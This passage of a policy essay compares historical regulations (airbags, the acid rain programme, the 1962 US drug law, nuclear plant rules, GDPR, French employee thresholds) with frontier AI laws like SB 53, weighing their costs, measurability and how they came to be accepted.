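Even when a rule causes only a small national loss of jobs, it can seriously harm particular workers. The acid rain programme moved demand from high-sulphur coal to low-sulphur coal, and a miner who lost his job in the Midwest gained nothing from a new one in Wyoming unless he could move there. Congress knew about this problem and encouraged early use of scrubbers, partly to protect producers of high-sulphur coal. According to Schmalensee and Stavins, this may have made the programme more expensive. Similarly, Colorado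 was forecast to lose 40,000 jobs because of its AI law, but some of those jobs might have moved to other companies or states.

### What made acceptance possible

Four conditions helped these rules gain acceptance. Frontier AI rules meet some of them, but not the ones that would make it easiest to tell whether a rule works.

| Condition | Car safety | Acid rain | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible benefits | Fewer deaths and injuries in crashes | Falling emissions, later evidence of better health | Mostly absent, because the main benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen |
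| Falling costs | Manufacturers had years to develop and test airbags | Cheaper coal and better equipment | Possible, but too early to know |
| Measurable standards | Protection in a crash at a set speed | Tons of sulphur dioxide, measured continuously | Deadlines and documents, but not the level of risk |
| Suppliers who profit | Makers of airbags and belts | Producers of low-sulphur coal, railways, makers of scrubbers | Auditors and testing companies, if laws require them |

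The lack of visible benefits is the hardest problem. If no AI catastrophe happens in the five years after SB 53, supporters could credit the law and critics could say there was never any danger. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Those flights were among the reasons engineers neglected safety warnings. A record without accidents is weak evidence of safety when failures are rare and very large. Incident reports could provide some evidence earlier, such as whether developers have fewer thefts of model weights or catch escaped models sooner.

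The other serious gap is measurement. Regulators could let power companies choose their own methods because they measured each plant's sulphur emissions and could check whether its permits covered them. The fine was $2,000 for each ton over the limit, and compliance was almost complete. SB 53 offers similar freedom but has no comparable measure of results.

Casper and colleagues cite research finding that scores on many tests meant to measure whether AI systems are harmless mostly reflected how capable the systems were. A developer could score better just by building a more capable model.

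Even a good measure can miss harm that a rule moves elsewhere. In the 1970s, power companies met limits on local air pollution partly by building more than 400 tall chimneys. The air near the plants got cleaner, but the wind carried the sulphur dioxide further away, where it fell as acid rain. This is one of the few clear cases where Hirschman's perversity argument held. An AI rule that measured only released models might similarly push risky work into models that companies use internally.

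Falling costs and suppliers with a stake in the rules are more likely to help AI laws gain acceptance. Compliance should cost less after the first year, because a developer can revise its safety framework instead of writing a new one. Once audits begin in Illinois in 2028, auditors will have a commercial reason to defend the requirement, even if the audits do little for safety. Their support would therefore help a law survive, but it wouldn't be evidence that the law works.

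### The rules that didn't survive

Airbags and the acid rain programme are well known partly because they turned out well. Their history can show that an industry's warnings are sometimes wrong, but not how often, because examples chosen for their success leave out the failures. If 20 of 100 rules that companies called excessive later became popular, an advocate could cite those 20 without mentioning the other 80.

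A fairer test would follow every rule that an industry called excessive in a particular period. It would include rules that lawmakers repealed, like the interlock, and rules that stayed in force despite high costs, like some in nuclear power and data protection. It would also record how each rule changed. Airbags became universal only after regulators had postponed, withdrawn and rewritten the requirement, so their success doesn't prove that the 1972 deadline was reasonable.

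Acceptance is also weak evidence that a rule was worth having. Drivers may accept airbags because they value them, or because the cost is hidden in the price of the car. A disclosure law for AI developers could likewise become accepted only because few people notice it.

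## Rules whose strictness had measurable costs

Some strict rules survived even though they were expensive. Researchers have tried to measure what people lost because of the American rules for new medicines, nuclear safety regulation and the EU's data protection law. Most of the estimates are disputed because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rules.

### The drugs that never arrived

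In 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on drug companies that charged high prices for new medicines of doubtful value. His reform might have failed without the thalidomide disaster, although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had kept that drug off the American market under the existing law. The manufacturer had given thalidomide to some American doctors for loosely supervised experiments, and reports of deformed babies in Europe caused alarm.

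The 1962 law gave the FDA control over clinical trials, which addressed this problem. It also removed the 180-day limit on the agency's reviews and required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The efficacy requirement had little to do with thalidomide, but it became the most disputed part of the law.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. He built a model from earlier data on prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 without the 1962 law, so he attributed the whole decline to the law. He concluded that patients lost far more from new drugs that never appeared than they saved by not buying useless ones,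 with a net loss equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

The economist Milton Friedman publicised the findings in a 1973 Newsweek column. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, put the net cost in preventable sickness and death at $300–400 million a year. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes policymakers' reception of such studies as "exceedingly chilly".

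There are good reasons to doubt the exact size of Peltzman's estimate. His model rests on only 15 years of data, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The model attributes that fall to market conditions and predicts that the number would have recovered without the law. If companies were instead running out of promising ideas, it might not have recovered.

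A comparison with Britain partly answers this objection, because British companies had access to the same science. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. This relative fall of 54% is smaller than the 66% in Peltzman's model for the same years, but both figures suggest a large effect. Peltzman thought the British comparison understated the effect, since a company might abandon a drug for both markets if American approval was too expensive.

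The value of the missing drugs is harder to measure. Peltzman estimated it from sales, which are a good guide to value only if doctors can tell which drugs work, and Kefauver doubted that they could. Peltzman got a similar result when he used expert ratings instead. But by 1984, the FDA's review of drugs approved before 1962 had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. The 1973 paper also left out the law's effects on safety, so the 5–10% figure doesn't cover all of the law's costs and benefits.

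The law also raised the cost of developing a drug. An article in the Cato Institute's journal cites an estimate of $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times the cost in the early 1960s. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies, which can spread such costs over more sales.

### Faster approval and its risks

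In October 1988, more than a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland to demand earlier access to experimental drugs. Many people with AIDS expected to die within a few years, so waiting for better evidence could be more dangerous to them than taking an unproven drug. The FDA let more patients use drugs still in trials. In 1992, it also began to approve some drugs for serious diseases based on early signs, such as a patient's immune cell count, provided companies confirmed the benefit later.

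In the same year, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies paid a fee with each application, and the FDA used the money to hire reviewers and agreed to meet deadlines. According to a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Much of the earlier delay evidently came from a shortage of staff rather than the standard of proof, which the law did not change.

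The evidence on safety is less clear. The same auditors found that companies had withdrawn a larger share of new drugs for safety reasons since the law, but the size of the increase depended on which years they compared. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal. This suggests reviewers rushed some decisions. But withdrawals are rare, so the margin of error ran from 1.3 to almost 28, and FDA staff disputed the data.

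Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* that faster access to drugs was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most 56,000. The first figure converts the drugs' economic value into years of life, so it isn't a count of patients who lived longer. Still, the gap is wide enough to make a net benefit likely.

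One reason the FDA hadn't sped up approval earlier, despite the large benefits, is that people blame a regulator more for a harmful approval than for a harmful delay. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year and kill 50 patients through side effects. A year's delay would prevent 50 deaths but allow 1,000 others, a net loss of 950 lives. But if the FDA approves the drug, reporters can find the families of the 50, whereas the people who die during a delay usually never learn that a treatment was coming. In 1974, the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that he couldn't find a single congressional investigation into a failure to approve a drug.

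AIDS patients were an exception because they knew the delays affected them and which drugs they were waiting for. People who would use a delayed AI model would rarely know either, so a regulator with the power to approve models might well be too cautious. But AI companies lose revenue during a delay and can afford lobbyists to complain about it.

### Why nuclear plants became more expensive

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American nuclear plants and found that costs more than doubled with each doubling of total nuclear capacity. Repeating a design generally didn't lower costs, since the first plant was the cheapest for three of the four most widely built standard designs.

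These figures leave out interest, which makes delays more expensive. A company that has borrowed $5 billion at 8%, for example, pays another $400 million for each year its plant isn't finished.

Critics of regulation blame the high cost of building nuclear plants on safety rules, which multiplied in the 1970s and after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Others blame design changes, poor project management or, for recent plants, the loss of experienced workers during the long pause in construction after the accident. These causes are difficult to separate. If a new rule forces engineers to redesign a pipe, a crew may have nothing to install, and a researcher visiting the site may blame the idle time on bad management.

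Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the cost increase for one standard type of plant came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. In 1988, the Department of Energy's cost database listed several causes for the rise, including new safety rules, designs that kept changing in response to them, and low morale. It didn't estimate how much each contributed. Interviews with workers point more towards management problems. Workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked tools or materials, had too little space or got in the way of other crews.

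The direct cost of a nuclear plant's containment building, an airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff whose inspections and supervision slowed the work, about 40% to other declines in on-site productivity, and about 30% to research and development, which included a new design.

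The share of the rise in nuclear plant costs caused by safety rules is unknown. The 30% estimate covers only the containment building, which made up 3–4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, and it counts only direct interference with construction. The building's new design relied on natural air flow for cooling, so that operators would have less to do in an emergency, and it needed a steel shell five times as thick. Eash-Gates and colleagues counted this change as research and development, though safety was one of the reasons for it. Safety rules may therefore have caused more than 30% of the increase in the building's cost.

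Recent projects suggest that inexperience matters too. At Vogtle in Georgia and at an abandoned project in South Carolina, crews placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. Vogtle's estimated cost rose from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020, and the final cost was over $30 billion. China, Japan and South Korea have built plants faster, but there is little independently checked data on their costs.

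### What the EU's data protection law cost

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. It requires organisations to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and gives people the right to see and delete data about themselves. The maximum fine for a company is €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) explains that the law's effects are hard to measure because researchers struggle to find a comparison group it didn't affect. The law covers foreign companies that serve EU residents, and some companies apply it to all their customers.

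Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and cut the number of new ones by 47.2%. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, so consumers probably lost little. The missing new apps mattered more, because nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed, and some of them might have become popular. Using an economic model, the team estimated that the value consumers get from apps would eventually fall by 32%, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

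In *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, Kollnig and Binns (2022) replied that Google had caused much of the decline by removing old and low-quality apps. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in one day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, saw no similar drop.

This objection is strong against the figure for apps that disappeared but weaker against the figure for new apps. Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out can't explain. But the fall began before May 2018, so it could reflect developers preparing for the law or a market that was already slowing. Their survey of 650 German developers offers more direct evidence. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. These are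 shares of developers, not of apps, and the survey missed developers who had left the business.

Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. Johnson cites a British study that found 12% fewer companies entering and 13% more leaving the industries that the data protection authority watched most closely, compared with other industries.

Investment in young companies also fell. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared venture capital deals in the EU with those in the United States. The monthly number of EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to US deals, according to the journal publisher's press release, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (INFORMS, 2021). The reduction was about 31% for companies that depended more on data. This difference makes the GDPR a more plausible cause than a general European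 slowdown, which would have affected other companies just as much.

But as with jobs at regulated plants, a relative reduction overstates the total loss if some of the money moved elsewhere. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that American investors pulled back from EU companies and turned to ones closer to home. The 2021 study also covers less than a year after the law took effect, and it can't show whether the unfunded companies would have made anything useful.

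The GDPR may also have helped large technology companies. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) reports that in the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, including Google and Facebook, so market concentration rose by 17%. Most of this effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. The study can't separate the effect of weak enforcement on the rebound from growth that would have happened anyway.

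*Innovation and the GDPR*, a review by Martin and von Grafenstein (2026), concludes that the law is probably doing significant harm to innovation in Europe, although some of the best-known studies have serious flaws.

### What people gained in privacy

The GDPR did provide some of the privacy it was meant to. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) followed 294 websites for 32 months. The law reduced the number of trackers (software that records what visitors do) by about four per site, or 14.79%, compared with sites it didn't cover. The effect was strongest for trackers that collect and share personal data, and limited for advertising trackers. Tracking increased on both groups of sites, so people in the EU encountered more trackers than before, but fewer than they would have without the law.

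Companies also stored less data under the GDPR. Johnson cites research by Demirer and colleagues on customers of Microsoft's cloud service, which found that by the law's second year EU companies stored 26% less data than comparable American ones. The same team calculated that the GDPR had raised the cost of storing data by 20%. The drop in storage is good for privacy if the missing data was sensitive or likely to leak, but some of that data may have been harmless and useful.

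Polish students surveyed before the GDPR took effect valued its new rights at an average of €6.50 a month. If all 450 million people in the EU felt the same, the total would be about €35 billion a year. Students may not be typical, though, and people often overstate what they would pay. The estimate mainly shows that a calculation of the GDPR's costs could be badly wrong if it values privacy at zero.

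### Why French companies stop at 49 employees

Lawmakers often exempt small firms to protect them from fixed costs like those of the GDPR, but an exemption can discourage firms from growing. In France, a company with 50 employees has many duties that one with 49 doesn't, such as extra staff consultation and profit sharing. An unusually large number of French companies therefore stay just below 50 employees.

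*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, examines how the 50-employee threshold affects innovation. A company that invents something successful usually has to hire more people, so the threshold makes invention less attractive to a company with 45 or 49 employees. The share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below the threshold. Companies of this size also respond to growing demand for their products with less innovation than other companies do.

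The economists estimated that the rules reduce total innovation in France by about 5%. They found that the rules mostly discouraged small improvements and had little effect on major inventions. The drop near the threshold comes directly from the data, but the 5% estimate depends on a model of how companies grow. The economists measured innovation mainly with patents, which miss many improvements, especially in software.

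### The features that made rules expensive

The table compares four notable features of these cases with current laws for frontier models, which differ on each of the five dimensions of stringency.

| Feature | Where it was expensive | Current frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs for small firms | Drug trials, GDPR compliance | SB 53, New York and Illinois spare most small developers; the proposed FRONTIER Act has lower thresholds |
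| Slow approval before sale | New medicines after 1962 | None requires approval |
| Vague duties | GDPR, where companies had to guess what regulators would accept | Mostly specific deadlines and documents, though developers decide how to manage risk |
| Rules that change during construction | Nuclear plants | New York has an office that can write further rules; the EU and Colorado changed their AI laws before some duties began |

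The evidence is strongest for slow approval and fixed costs. MIT Sloan cites surveys that put the cost of GDPR compliance at $1.7 million for smaller firms and up to $70 million for large ones. The large firms paid up to about 40 times as much, but many have thousands of times the revenue. *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments*, a working paper from the Finnish research institute ETLA, found that strict privacy laws reduced drug and biotechnology companies' research spending by about 39% within four years, and by more at small and medium-sized companies.

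Evidence for the other two features is less direct. Jia, Jin and Wagman suggest that uncertainty about the GDPR deterred investors, but they didn't measure how much of the decline in investment was due to that uncertainty. The claim that changing rules made nuclear plants more expensive is plausible and well documented, but nobody has reliably separated the effect of those changes from other causes.

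By these standards, a law like SB 53 should impose a fairly light burden. The vetoed SB 1047 had more of the burdensome features, such as a release ban that depended on the vague term "unreasonable risk". The medicine and nuclear cases are therefore more relevant to the rules that legislators dropped than to the ones they passed.

The comparison with medicines is also misleading because an AI model may be sold for a much shorter time. A three-month delay shortens a drug's 12-year sales period by about 2%, but it shortens the sales period of an AI model replaced after 12 months by 25%. If legislators required approval for frontier models, each month of review could cost the developer a larger share of its sales than it costs a drug company.

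When rules change, a nuclear builder may have to tear out concrete, while an AI developer can rewrite a safety framework in a few weeks. A rule change would be comparably expensive for the developer only if it meant abandoning or repeating a training run that had already started. Laws that mostly require documents are unlikely to require that.

The French and GDPR studies also compare many companies, while only a few developers train frontier models. Researchers can't look for an unusual cluster just below $500 million in revenue if there are only a dozen companies to count. Few developers would hold back sales to avoid publishing a framework, since the most successful ones expect to earn far more than the threshold. The compute threshold is easier to avoid. A developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^25, which might save it some paperwork and reduce performance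 very little, without making the model noticeably safer.

The Trump administration's June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models are the government action that most resembles the expensive cases, though they were not a law. They amounted to a form of approval with unclear criteria, and the administration imposed them after the companies had built the models.
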